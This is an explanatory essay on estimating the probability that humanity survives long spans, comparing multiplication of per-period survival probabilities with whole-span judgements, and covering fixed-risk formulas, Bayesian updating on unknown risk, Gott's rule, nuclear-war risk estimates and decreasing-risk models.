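# Estimating Long-Run Survival: Multiplying Per-Period Probabilities or Judging the Whole Span

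## Survival claims and two ways of putting a number on them

A survival claim is a claim that a named thing will last through a stated span of time. Two examples are "humanity will survive another million years" and "no country will use a nuclear weapon in war before 2100". People who study catastrophic risks put probabilities on such claims, although they can't observe many humanities and count how many last. These probabilities are credences, meaning probabilities that a person assigns to claims to measure how strongly they believe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident of a claim and so has a credence of 0.8 in it.

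There are two ways to arrive at a credence in a survival claim. In holistic assignment, a person considers the whole span at once, weighs whatever seems relevant, and picks a probability. In conjunctive assignment, they divide the span into periods, estimate the probability of surviving each period given survival up to that point, and multiply the estimates. The second method is called conjunctive because it treats the claim as a conjunction, such as "humanity survives this century, and the next, and the one after that."

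The two methods can give very different results. In a forum thread that began in December 2020, AGB (2020), in *AGB's Quick takes*, supposed that civilisation has a 50% chance of surviving the next 10,000 years, the same chance of surviving the following 20,000, then the 40,000 after those, and so on. A billion years takes between 16 and 17 such steps, so the chance of lasting that long is roughly 0.001%. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the same thread, asking whether a very stable civilisation is possible and whether people would try to build one. He put the chance of surviving a billion years at about one half, even if humanity never leaves Earth. Neither estimate contains an arithmetic error, yet Christiano's is tens of thousands of times larger than AGB's.

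"Conjunctive" and "holistic" are descriptive labels and don't imply that either procedure is better. Forecasting research has its own terms for much the same distinction. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, use "decomposition" for breaking a problem into parts, forecasting each part and recombining the results, which Howard Raiffa had called "the spirit of decision analysis" in 1968. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, contrast decomposition with "direct assessment". Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, use "conditioned" and "unconditioned (direct)", and Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) use both "holistic" and "decomposed" in their title. Conjunctive assignment is one kind of decomposition, in which the forecaster splits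 the problem by time.

### The chain rule

The rule behind the multiplication follows from the standard formula for conditional credence. A person's credence in X given E equals their credence in X and E together, divided by their credence in E. Multiply both sides by the credence in E, and the credence in "X and E" comes out as the credence in E times the credence in X given E. Repeating that step for each further period gives the chain rule:

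P(survive n periods) = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

Each p here is a conditional survival probability, the probability of surviving that period given survival up to its start.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the first century, a 95% chance of surviving the second if it survives the first, and a 98% chance of surviving the third if it survives the first two. The chance of surviving through the second century is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the chance of surviving through the third is 0.855 × 0.98 ≈ 0.838, or about 84%. The remaining 16% consists of a 10% chance that humanity ends in the first century, 4.5% in the second and 1.7% in the third.

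It is easy to multiply the wrong numbers. In the example, 95% is the chance that humanity survives the second century if it survives the first, while the chance that it will be alive in 200 years is 85.5%. Someone who mistakenly multiplies the chances of being alive at the end of each century will compute 0.90 × 0.855 × 0.838 and get 64%, which counts the dangers of the first century three times.

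The chain rule holds whether or not the centuries are independent. If a lasting peace would make all three centuries safe, surviving the first is some evidence of that peace, so the conditional probabilities for the second and third should be higher. Someone who ignores such links will multiply the wrong conditional probabilities.

The rule is also an identity, as writing each conditional probability as a fraction shows. The second factor is the chance of surviving two centuries divided by the chance of surviving one, and the third is the chance of surviving three divided by the chance of surviving two. Multiplying the factors cancels everything except the chance of surviving three centuries. The same happens with 30 decades or 300 single years. If a person's credences are already consistent with each other, how they split the 300 years therefore does not affect their estimate for the whole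 span.

Philosophers call this fitting together coherence: the agreement of a set of credences with the rules of probability. The traditional argument for it runs through betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, who will pay $75 and $30 for two tickets of which exactly one pays out $100, and so loses $5 whatever happens. A survival claim can produce the same trouble. Suppose someone holds the three conditional probabilities above but, judging the three centuries as a whole, says 50%. They will sell for $50 a ticket that pays $100 if humanity survives all three. They will also regard the following rolling bet as fair: stake $83.79 on the first century and receive $93.10 if humanity survives it, stake that on the second century for $98, and stake the $98 on the third for $100. Having sold the ticket and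 bought the rolling bet, they are $33.79 down. If humanity survives, the $100 they win goes straight to the holder of the ticket. If it does not, both bets pay nothing. (Who would settle up in that case is another matter, but the prices conflict all the same.)

Some philosophers object that losing money is a practical fault, not a fault in belief. They prefer an argument from accuracy, which holds that for any incoherent set of credences, some other set is more accurate however the facts turn out. Both arguments imply that the person in the example has to change at least one probability, but neither determines which. They could raise the 50% to 84%, lower the three conditional probabilities to about 79% each, or choose values in between.

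Most people are not even in that position, because they lack most of the numbers. Hardly anyone has a credence about whether humanity would survive the 4,312th century from now, given that it had survived the previous 4,311. Several philosophers, including Bruno de Finetti, have defended a version of the coherence requirement that permits such gaps, provided the person could fill them without breaking the rules. So the practical question about survival claims is which number someone who has settled neither should form first, and which they should trust if they form both and the two conflict.

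Anyone who estimates the chance of surviving a billion years has to accept an extreme probability, either for the whole span or for some of the millennia in it. AGB points out that a billion years is a million millennia, so the credence in surviving that long is a product of a million conditional probabilities. If a person refuses to assign any probability above 99.99% or below 0.01%, the largest product they can reach is 0.9999 to the millionth power, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is far below their own minimum.

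### Period risk, cumulative risk and the fixed-risk formula

Writers on the subject discuss risk more often than survival. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes period risk from cumulative risk. Period risk is the probability of failing within a period, given survival up to its start. In the three-century example, the period risks are 10%, 5% and 2%. Cumulative risk is the probability of failing at least once over the whole span, here 16%. Adding the period risks gives 17%, which is slightly too high because humanity faces the later risks only if it survives the earlier ones.

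Period risk is also called hazard, a term from the study of lifespans. Stroustrup (2018), in *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging*, defines the hazard as the probability that an individual now alive will soon die, and shows that the hazard at every age determines the survival curve, the share of a population still alive at each age. The survival curve also determines the hazard. The hazard doubles about every eight years of age in humans but stays nearly constant in the naked mole-rat.

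The simplest model of a long future gives humanity a mole-rat's hazard. In this fixed-risk model, the period risk r is known and is the same in every period, so the chain rule multiplies the same factor N times:

P(survive N periods) = (1 − r)^N

Cumulative risk is then 1 − (1 − r)^N. In reality nobody knows the risk, and it may rise or fall, but the formula is where most calculations start. It gives these chances of survival:

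| Risk per century | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵⁸ |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because, when r is small, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on r times N. The chance is about 90% when that product is 0.1, 50% when it is 0.7, 37% when it is 1, and 0.005% when it is 10. A risk of 1% a century therefore leaves about a 90% chance of surviving ten centuries but almost no chance of surviving a thousand.

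In March 2026, the physicist and Nobel laureate David Gross used the formula publicly when he told a conference in Erlangen that "the half-life of humanity is currently around 35 years", as Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* reports. He assumed a nuclear war risk of about 2% a year, which he called a crude estimate. At 2% a year, the chance of avoiding war falls to one half after 34 years, so his arithmetic is sound. In remarks that NDTV carried, Gross called the 35 years an "expected lifetime", which is a different quantity. Under a fixed risk of 2% a year, the average wait for a war is 50 years, because a few long waits raise the average.

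The larger problem with the survival claim is that Gross's 2% is the yearly risk of nuclear war, which need not kill everyone. If one in ten such wars did, the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war would be about 0.2% and the half-life about 350 years.

Small errors in r can greatly change the estimated chance of survival over long spans. Over 1,000 centuries, a survival probability of 99.9% a century gives a 37% chance of lasting the whole time, while 99% a century gives 0.004%. A difference of less than one percentage point per century therefore changes the result by a factor of about 8,500. If each factor is a fraction k of its true value, the product is k^N of its true value. Errors in different periods partly cancel when some are too high and others too low, but they cannot cancel in the fixed-risk model because it uses the same estimate N times.

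Nobody estimates the risk of a single century to within a percentage point. Thorstad collects three well-known figures: the philosopher Toby Ord's 16.6% for existential risk, a median of 19% among people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% for the collapse of civilisation by the end of the century. These figures concern slightly different events. Each is also a judgement of a whole century at once, so a conjunctive assignment built on any of them starts from a holistic one.

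Working backwards from the whole span to a single period shrinks errors when they are measured in percentage points. Suppose the right chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is 61% and a person says 37%. In the fixed-risk model, their answer implies a risk of 0.1% a century instead of 0.05%, which is double the right figure but only 0.05 percentage points higher.

For the longest spans in this literature, the required risks are tiny. A billion years is ten million centuries. To have a 50% chance of lasting that long at a fixed risk, humanity needs r to be about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by ten million, or about 7 in 100 million per century. A 1% chance requires a risk of about 46 in 100 million, and a 99% chance requires about 1 in a billion. In this model, any credence between 1% and 99% that humanity will last a billion more years therefore implies a risk per century below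 one in two million. Even a fixed risk of one in a million per century leaves only about a 0.005% chance of lasting that long.

### What depends on the number

Arguments about how much to spend on preventing human extinction often depend on how long humanity would otherwise last. In his doctoral dissertation, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) gives an influential estimate of the probability that people will still exist in a billion years, roughly as long as Earth stays habitable. He counts as people any intelligent descendants who replace *Homo sapiens*. He argues that a credence below 1% or above 99% would require unreasonable certainty about the future, and he conservatively assumes at least 1%.

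That is a holistic assignment, which Beckstead then multiplies by a second probability. He assumes that, given survival for a billion years, there is at least a 1% chance that our descendants settle other star systems and last 100 trillion years. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1-in-10,000 chance of lasting 100 trillion years, which is worth 10 billion years in expectation. Beckstead therefore uses the chain rule too, but with two very long periods instead of millions of short ones. On his figures, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years of civilisation.

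Assuming a fixed risk leads to a very different valuation. In *The expected value of the long-term future*, Sittler (2018) derives the expected number of further centuries under a constant risk r per century as (1 − r)/r. At a risk of 1%, that is 99 centuries. At 0.1%, which most writers in this debate would consider optimistic for the present century, it is 999 centuries, or about 100,000 years. At that lower rate, reducing this century's risk by one in a million adds about five weeks to the expected future.

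Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to a claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives, since a billion more years on Earth could hold 10¹⁶ lives. Thorstad replies that the cut sounds small only because it is a cut in cumulative risk. A fixed risk per century would have to be below about 1.8 in a million for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting the billion years. (Thorstad prints 1.6, but the slip does not affect his point.) Many who share Bostrom's concern put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, about 100,000 times that limit.

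Sittler also discusses Beckstead's 1%. He restates survival for a billion years as ten million smaller claims joined by "and", and remarks that a very low credence in it then seems less overconfident. But he thinks further progress requires explicit assumptions about what would cause extinction, and so about how the risk in one century relates to the risk in the next, rather than a judgment about whether 1% sounds cautious or daring.

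## Treating each period survived as evidence about the risk

Even if the risk is the same in every century, someone who doesn't know that risk can't simply put their best estimate into the fixed-risk formula. Over long spans, doing so can make a substantial chance of survival look close to zero.

Suppose someone has 90% credence that the risk is 10% a century and 10% credence that it is 1 in 100 million. Their credence that humanity fails in the coming century is the average of the two risks weighted by credence, or 9%. If they put 9% into the fixed-risk formula for ten million centuries, they get 0.91 to the ten-millionth power, a number with more than 400,000 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

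The right method is to calculate the chance of survival under each hypothesis, then average the results, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. If the risk is 10% a century, humanity has almost no chance of lasting ten million centuries. If the risk is 1 in 100 million a century, the chance is about 90%. With a 90% probability on the first hypothesis and 10% on the second, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.905, or about 9%.

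Both calculations start from the same beliefs and give the same answer for the first century. They diverge because the shortcut uses a 91% chance of survival for every century, and that figure is right only for the first. Surviving the first century is weak evidence for the safer hypothesis. To update on it, Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in each hypothesis by the probability of survival under it, then rescales so that the credences add up to one. The credence in the 10% risk drops from 90% to 0.81/0.91, or 89%, and the risk for the second century is therefore 8.9%. The decline speeds up later:

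| Centuries survived | Credence that the risk is 10% | Risk in the next century | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 89% | 8.9% | 91% |
| 10 | 76% | 7.6% | 41% |
| 21 | 50% | 5.0% | 20% |
| 50 | 4.4% | 0.44% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.002% | 10.0% |

Over ten centuries the shortcut is close, giving 39% instead of the correct 41%, but over a hundred centuries it gives 0.008% instead of 10%.

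The later rows describe what the person should believe now, before any of these centuries pass, about the risk humanity would face if it were still here at those dates. Survival doesn't make humanity safer in this example. Ord (2023) illustrates this in *The Lindy Effect* with a radioactive particle of unknown half-life. The longer the particle lasts, the longer an observer should expect it to continue to last, although nothing about it has changed.

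The final 9% comes almost entirely from the 10% credence in the safer hypothesis. Someone who gave that hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance would estimate the probability of surviving the whole span at about one in a million.

### When the risk is constant but unknown

The shortcut underestimates the chance of surviving more than one period whenever the risk is constant but unknown. For any set of credences about r, the average of (1 − r)^N is larger than (1 − average r)^N, unless N = 1 or the person is certain of r. This is because (1 − r)^N curves upwards when plotted against r, so a risk below the average raises the chance of survival by more than a risk equally far above the average lowers it. For example, if r is equally likely to be 0 or 20%, the chance of surviving two periods is the average of 100% and 64%, which is 82%, compared with 81% for a known risk of 10%.

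Statisticians call a model exchangeable if the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Imagine a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one third, because the first draw reveals the colour of the rest. Multiplying one third by itself 100 times gives 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ instead. De Finetti proved that any endless exchangeable series of yes-or-no outcomes is equivalent to flipping a coin of unknown bias. Extinction can happen only once, so an exchangeable model of human survival treats each century as a flip of the same coin and stops at the first failure.

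The arithmetic is especially simple with a beta distribution, a standard way to spread credence over an unknown probability. The version written Beta(1, b) has an average risk of 1/(1 + b). After humanity survives n periods, Bayes' rule turns it into Beta(1, b + n), so the chance of surviving the next period is (b + n)/(b + n + 1). The chain rule then gives:

P(survive N periods) = b/(b + 1) × (b + 1)/(b + 2) × ... × (b + N − 1)/(b + N) = b/(b + N)

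Multiplying per-period probabilities works here. Each period survived is evidence that the risk is lower than it seemed, so each probability is a little higher than the one before. A person who raises the probabilities to match this evidence gets the same number as one who averages over the whole span.

Setting b to 1 treats every risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely, as Pierre-Simon Laplace did in 1814. He imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white and putting each one back. After n white balls and no black ones, his rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next will be black.

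If time is continuous, a gamma distribution can also represent uncertainty about the hazard. With shape a and rate parameter c, the chance of surviving to time t is (c/(c + t))^a. In the long run, this power law falls far more slowly than the exponential decline under a known hazard. Sozou worked out the case a = 1 in 1998, in a study of why people and animals value delayed rewards less. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that an animal that stores food may lose it to a raider, at a constant rate that it does not know. If a = 1 and the average hazard is k, the animal's chance of still having the food at time t is 1/(1 + kt). When kt is 10, this chance is 9%, compared with 0.005% if the hazard is known to be k.

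### Groups that seem to grow safer

Engineers and demographers found the same pattern in groups whose members differ. In 1963 the statistician Frank Proschan studied failures of air-conditioning equipment on a fleet of jets. In the pooled records, the failure rate fell over time, as if the equipment improved with use. Proschan showed that the pooled rate could fall even if each aircraft had a constant rate, provided the rates differed between aircraft, because the equipment still running after a long time is mostly on the aircraft with the lowest rates.

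In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) describe a population in which 80% of members have a constant hazard of 0.06 and 20% have a constant hazard of 0.01. The hazard for the whole group starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by time 75, because most of the remaining survivors belong to the safer minority. Vaupel and Yashin apply the same idea to released prisoners, who become less likely to return to crime the longer they have been out. This decline could occur because individuals reform over time, or because some never intended to reoffend and the others have a constant risk.

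Patricio (2026), in *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy*, reproduces the fall in death rates during childhood using children whose individual risks never fall. He notes that the same curve could arise if individual children did become hardier, and that population data alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

There is only one humanity, so in a claim about its survival, competing hypotheses about its risk take the place of the members of a group. The risk may fall over time, or it may stay constant while our estimate of it falls as evidence accumulates. If both give the same survival curve, the difference doesn't affect the chance of surviving the whole span, but it does matter for judging whether precautions are working. A century of nuclear peace might mean that governments had learned to manage their weapons, or that the danger was always smaller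 than people feared.

### Lasting as long again

Suppose a thing has a constant hazard somewhere between 0 and K, and every value in that range is equally credible. Ord shows that the chance of its lasting to time t is (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt). Once Kt is large, this is close to 1/(Kt). If the thing has already lasted for a time t₀, its chance of reaching a total age t is therefore 1/(Kt) divided by 1/(Kt₀), and K cancels:

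P(reach age t, given age t₀) = t₀/t

The thing has a one-in-two chance of reaching twice its present age, a one-in-three chance of reaching three times that age, and a one-in-ten chance of reaching ten times. Laplace's urn leads to almost the same rule, since after n draws that are all white, there is a 50% chance that the next n + 1 are also white.

The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot called a version of this "Lindy's Law", after a story about comedians' careers and a delicatessen called Lindy's. Many writers now use "Lindy effect" for any case in which a longer past implies a longer expected future. According to Ord, the effect can occur even when a thing is wearing out. If the hazard rises as a power of time but its scale is unknown, survival is evidence that the scale is low, and this can lower the estimated hazard by more than wear raises it. The effect disappears if the hazard rises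 exponentially, as it does for people in old age.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the rule in a different way. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that nothing was special about the moment of his visit. He therefore had a 50% chance of seeing the Wall in the middle half of its existence, in which case it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. Caves's *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* quotes Gott's account, which ends with the Wall coming down 20 years later.

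*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. Gott's rule gives it a 95% chance of ending between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years from now. The rule puts its chance of lasting another million years at 200,000/1,200,000, or about 17%, and another billion at about 0.02%. AGB's doubling steps follow the same rule for a civilisation about 10,000 years old. Counting from the start of civilisation instead of the start of the species lowers the chance of lasting another billion years by a factor of 20. The rule gives no basis for choosing between these starting points.

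The physicist Carlton Caves has attacked Gott's reasoning in two papers. In the second, *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), he agrees that half of all things a person comes across at random moments are in the first half of their existence. But this is true only before the person learns how old the thing is. For example, a 60-year-old does not have a 50% chance of living to 120. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six oldest, all over ten. Caves would bet, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

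Gott's successful predictions support his rule less than they seem to. He applied his 95% range to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared, and by 2016, 42 had closed, all within the range. Of 313 world leaders in power that day, about 94% left office within the range. But Ord points out that the rule is well calibrated for any pattern of lifespans. If someone guessed, in every year of every person's life, that the person would live as long again as they already had, half the guesses would be too high and half too low, even though the guesses would be far too low for infants and far too high for the old.

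Ord and Caves also disagree about a Bayesian argument for the rule. In the version Ord recounts, Gott starts with equal credence in every order of magnitude of total lifespan, then lowers his credence in long lifespans because a visitor arriving at random is unlikely to see a long-lived thing so early in its life. Caves objects that such a visitor is also more likely to come across a long-lived thing. He argues that the two effects cancel, so learning a thing's age should only rule out the lifespans it has already exceeded. Gott's rule then requires a different prior (a person's credences before considering the evidence), in which the density for a total lifespan T is proportional to 1/T². Caves recommends that prior only for things with no identifiable time scale.

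Caves's objection does not undermine the derivation from an unknown hazard, which does not rely on random visitors. A survival chance close to 1/(Kt) corresponds to a density of lifespans close to 1/(Kt²), which has the shape he requires. His warning about time scales still applies to humanity, though. Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years, and people have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years. Humanity's survival for the 200,000 years before that is poor evidence about nuclear risk, because the weapons did not yet exist.

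### The yearly risk of nuclear war

The most developed argument for applying one fixed risk to many years concerns nuclear war. In *An existential discussion*, Hellman and Cerf (2021) debate whether to put a number on that risk. Hellman thinks they should, while Cerf prefers a purely qualitative case. Hellman estimates the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, by which he means between roughly 0.3% and 3%.

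Hellman reaches his estimate by ruling out a higher and a lower one. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, he rejects 10% a year because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years of mutual deterrence without a nuclear war. He rejects 0.1% a year because present policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he adds that one crisis in 66 years on the scale of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis implies about 15 in 1,000 years, and that at least one of the 15 would probably end in nuclear war.

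The upper limit is inferred from survival. The lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and the people involved disagreed widely. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. On Bundy's figure, 15 such crises together carry only a 14% chance of a nuclear exchange, and 0.1% a year no longer looks too low. Hellman answers that later discoveries make the low estimates hard to believe. American destroyers had forced Soviet submarines to the surface without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes, and a crew member later reported that one captain had ordered his torpedo made ready.

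Hellman then applies the yearly risk of nuclear war to a child born today, with a life expectancy of about 85 years. The chance of a nuclear war within that lifetime is 25% if the yearly risk is a third of a percent, 57% if it is 1%, and 92% if it is 3%.

He defends using the same risk every year, though he accepts that the real risk has varied enormously. He estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably held more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years. But no one can tell when the next such month will come, so he calls a time-invariant model "both reasonable and perhaps the only one possible". He considers it reasonable to extend the estimate over the next several decades, but not over a million years, because major events would change the risk appreciably in that time.

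The defence supports giving every future year the same risk when nothing distinguishes one from another, but it doesn't support treating that risk as known, and Hellman's own range spans a factor of about ten. An exchangeable model also assumes a single underlying rate for all years, so it is time-invariant too, but it treats that rate as unknown. Suppose someone gives equal credence to annual risks of a third of a percent, 1% and 3%. The average is 1.44%, and if that were the known risk, the chance of 85 years without nuclear war would be 29%. Averaging the chances of survival under each of the three rates gives 42%. Hellman mentions using a probability distribution over the rate, but leaves it for later studies.

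A forum post about nuclear forecasts made a general objection to treating forecasts like coin flips. Someone who knows that a coin is fair will still expect heads half the time after a million heads in a row, but someone who puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year should lower that figure after 50 peaceful years. The post compared a fixed yearly risk of 5% with a model that starts at 5% and lowers the risk after each peaceful year. The chance of a century without nuclear war is 0.6% with the fixed risk and 17% with the updating model. With more realistic inputs, the probability of a nuclear war within the century was 76% with the fixed risk and 57% with the updating model.

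The beta distribution provides a quick check. Beta(1, 19) has an average annual risk of 5% and gives a 19/119 chance of a peaceful century, or 16%. Beta(1, 99) has an average annual risk of 1% and gives a 99/199 chance of a peaceful century, so the chance of war within the century is about 50%, compared with 63% if the annual risk is known to be 1%.

These answers depend on how sure the person is of the yearly figure. In general, Beta(a, b) has an average of a/(a + b), and it concentrates more tightly around that average as the two numbers grow. All four people in the following table put the chance of nuclear war next year at 1%:

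| Credence about the yearly risk | Chance of 100 years of peace | Chance of 1,000 years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Beta(10, 990) | 38% | 0.1% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 50% | 9% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 78% | 63% |

A forecast for next year therefore barely constrains the forecast for the next millennium. The person in the last row is so much more hopeful because they think there is about a 50% chance that the annual risk is below 0.01%. They suspect that deterrence is either very safe or quite dangerous, and a long peace would persuade them that it is safe.

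Hellman's argument about near misses is a reason to doubt that last row. He compares each year to a coin toss in which tails means peace, and argues that it matters whether the coin fell flat at once or teetered on its edge first. A peaceful year that included the Cuban crisis is weaker evidence of safety than an uneventful one, and may even be evidence of danger. A model that records only war or no war leaves out that information and so assigns too much probability to low rates. Taking near misses into account moves a person towards the upper rows of the table, where credence is more concentrated and the fixed-risk formula produces a smaller error.

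The same reasoning applies in reverse when deriving a yearly risk from a long-range forecast. A 50% chance of war within a century implies about 0.7% a year if the risk is fixed and known. Under a Beta(1, b) model, the same forecast implies about 1% for the coming year, and the risk falls with each year of peace.

### How much depends on the prior

Differences in the prior that hardly affect the estimated chance of surviving the coming century can greatly change the estimate for ten million centuries. Suppose a person doesn't know the order of magnitude of the risk and uses a log-uniform prior, which gives equal credence to each tenfold range between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹ per century. Under the fixed-risk formula, survival is nearly certain if the risk per century, r, is far below 10⁻⁷ and practically impossible if r is far above it. Five of the eleven tenfold ranges lie below 10⁻⁷, and averaging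 over the whole prior gives a survival chance of about 43%.

If the person instead considers any risk below 10⁻⁸ impossible, only one of the remaining seven powers of ten lies below 10⁻⁷, and the chance drops to about 11%. Other priors give still lower figures:

| Credence about the risk per century | Risk in the next century | Chance of surviving ten million centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹ | 0.4% | 43% |
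| Log-uniform, 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹ | 0.6% | 11% |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹ | 0.9% | 1 in 3 million |
| Uniform, 0 to 10% | 5% | 1 in a million |

The three log-uniform priors give survival estimates that differ by only half a percentage point for the next century but by a factor of more than a million for the whole span. The uniform prior includes risks down to zero, but it assigns only one millionth of its weight to risks below 10⁻⁷, so it gives a tiny chance of survival.

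Humanity's record cannot do much to settle which prior is right. The species has survived about 2,000 centuries, which is strong evidence against a constant risk of 1% a century. But a risk of 10⁻⁴ would have left an 82% chance of surviving that long, and a risk of 10⁻¹² would have made it almost certain, so the record barely favours the lower figure. Over the next ten million centuries, the first risk would make extinction practically certain and the second would make survival practically certain. (Some philosophers would discount the record further, on the ground that nobody would be around to ask the question if humanity had already died out.)

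Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, ask how long a detected signal from alien technology is likely to last in total, given that longer-lasting signals are easier to detect. They assume that signals have started at a steady rate and that the density of lifetimes L is proportional to L^(−α) between one year and a billion years. With α = 1, the log-uniform prior, there is a 95% chance that the signal lasts less than about 950 million years. With α = 3, that figure falls to 20 years. They have no sample of alien signals from which to estimate α.

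Estimates of long-run survival depend most on the lowest risk that a person considers possible. Ord notes that if the person is certain the hazard exceeds some minimum above zero, the survival probability eventually stops following the power law and declines exponentially, however uncertain the person is about the hazard's exact value. By then, a person who has survived that long has largely ruled out the higher risks, and further survival cannot lower the estimated risk below the minimum.

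The risk from asteroids may indicate roughly where that minimum lies. Hellman puts the chance of an extinction-level impact at around 1 in 100 million a year, or about 1 in a million a century. If that risk never fell, humanity's chance of lasting ten million centuries would be at most about 0.005%, whatever the prior. Anyone who gives humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving that long must therefore expect people to reduce even the natural risks far below their present level, for example by deflecting asteroids or settling beyond Earth, and so cannot believe that the risk is constant.

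## Risk that changes over time, and survival without end

In an exchangeable model, a person's estimate of the risk falls with each century survived, but the risk itself stays constant. Real risks change over time. People may learn to deflect asteroids, or invent weapons that make each century more dangerous than the last. If the risk falls fast enough, humanity has a chance of lasting forever, even if no century is completely safe.

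### When the risks add up to a finite total

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asks what it would take for something to last for ever, whether a computer file, a species or a civilisation. If the risk in each period is fixed and above zero, the chance of surviving for ever is zero, so the risk must shrink towards zero over time. It must also shrink fast enough that the risks of all the periods add up to a finite sum. If they do, and no period's risk is 100%, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero.

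This follows from two bounds. First, the chance of failing at least once is never more than the sum of the period risks. If that sum is finite, then from some century onwards the remaining risks add up to less than one half, so humanity has a better than even chance of surviving all of those centuries once it reaches them. Its chance of reaching them is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so the chance of surviving forever is also positive. Second, for a period risk r, 1 − r is never larger than e^(−r), so the chance of survival is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the risks. If S grows without limit, this bound goes to zero.

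Suppose the risk is 20% this century and halves every century after that. The risks add up to 40%, so the two bounds put the chance of lasting for ever between 60% and 67%. Multiplying out the factors gives 65%. Other patterns that start at 20% turn out very differently:

| Risk in successive centuries | 10 centuries | 100 centuries | Ten million centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 20% | 11% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | practically 0 | 0 |
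| 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 1/8 ... | 29% | 3.8% | 1 in 2.5 million | 0 |
| 20% divided by 1, 4, 9, 16 ... | 72% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% ... | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the second row, the risks shrink towards zero, but too slowly to leave any chance of surviving for ever. They fall roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of the century, and the sum of 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and so on grows without limit. Estimates from Laplace's rule follow the same pattern, so applying it to humanity also gives no chance of surviving for ever. Extinction may still be very far off. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that expected lifespan can be infinite even when eventual extinction is certain, as in the second row.

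The third row shows that the risk does not have to fall exponentially for its sum to be finite. Dividing the initial risk by any power of n above 1 is enough, though the sum can still be large. Eubanks measures the total danger as the time the initial risk would have to last, unchanged, to give the same chance of survival. For the halving pattern, this is 1.9 centuries at 20%. If the risk instead falls roughly as 1/n^1.01, it is about 100 centuries at 20%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 1 in 6 billion.

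Over a finite span, the chance of survival depends on the sum of the period risks. As in the fixed-risk model, an even chance of survival requires these risks to total about 0.69, provided each is small. One century at one in six accounts for about a quarter of that total. In a reply to Thorstad, Ord describes a policy that would limit the sum, a constitution for humanity that commits each generation to a diminishing share of a finite budget of existential risk.

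### Many copies and shared disasters

Making copies can lower the risk. Eubanks imagines a file on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year. Every year the owner adds one more drive in a separate place and rebuilds any that have failed. The file is lost only if every drive fails in the same year, so the yearly risk is 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%, and so on. This gives the file a 29% chance of lasting forever.

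The same idea applies to descendants, in a branching process. Suppose each settlement founds a random number of new ones before it ends, following a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events) with a mean of 1.1. A third of settlements then have no daughter settlements. Let s be the chance that a settlement's line lasts for ever. The number of daughter settlements whose lines last for ever is also Poisson, with a mean of 1.1s, and the original line dies out if that number is zero. So s = 1 − e^(−1.1s), which gives s as about 17.6%.

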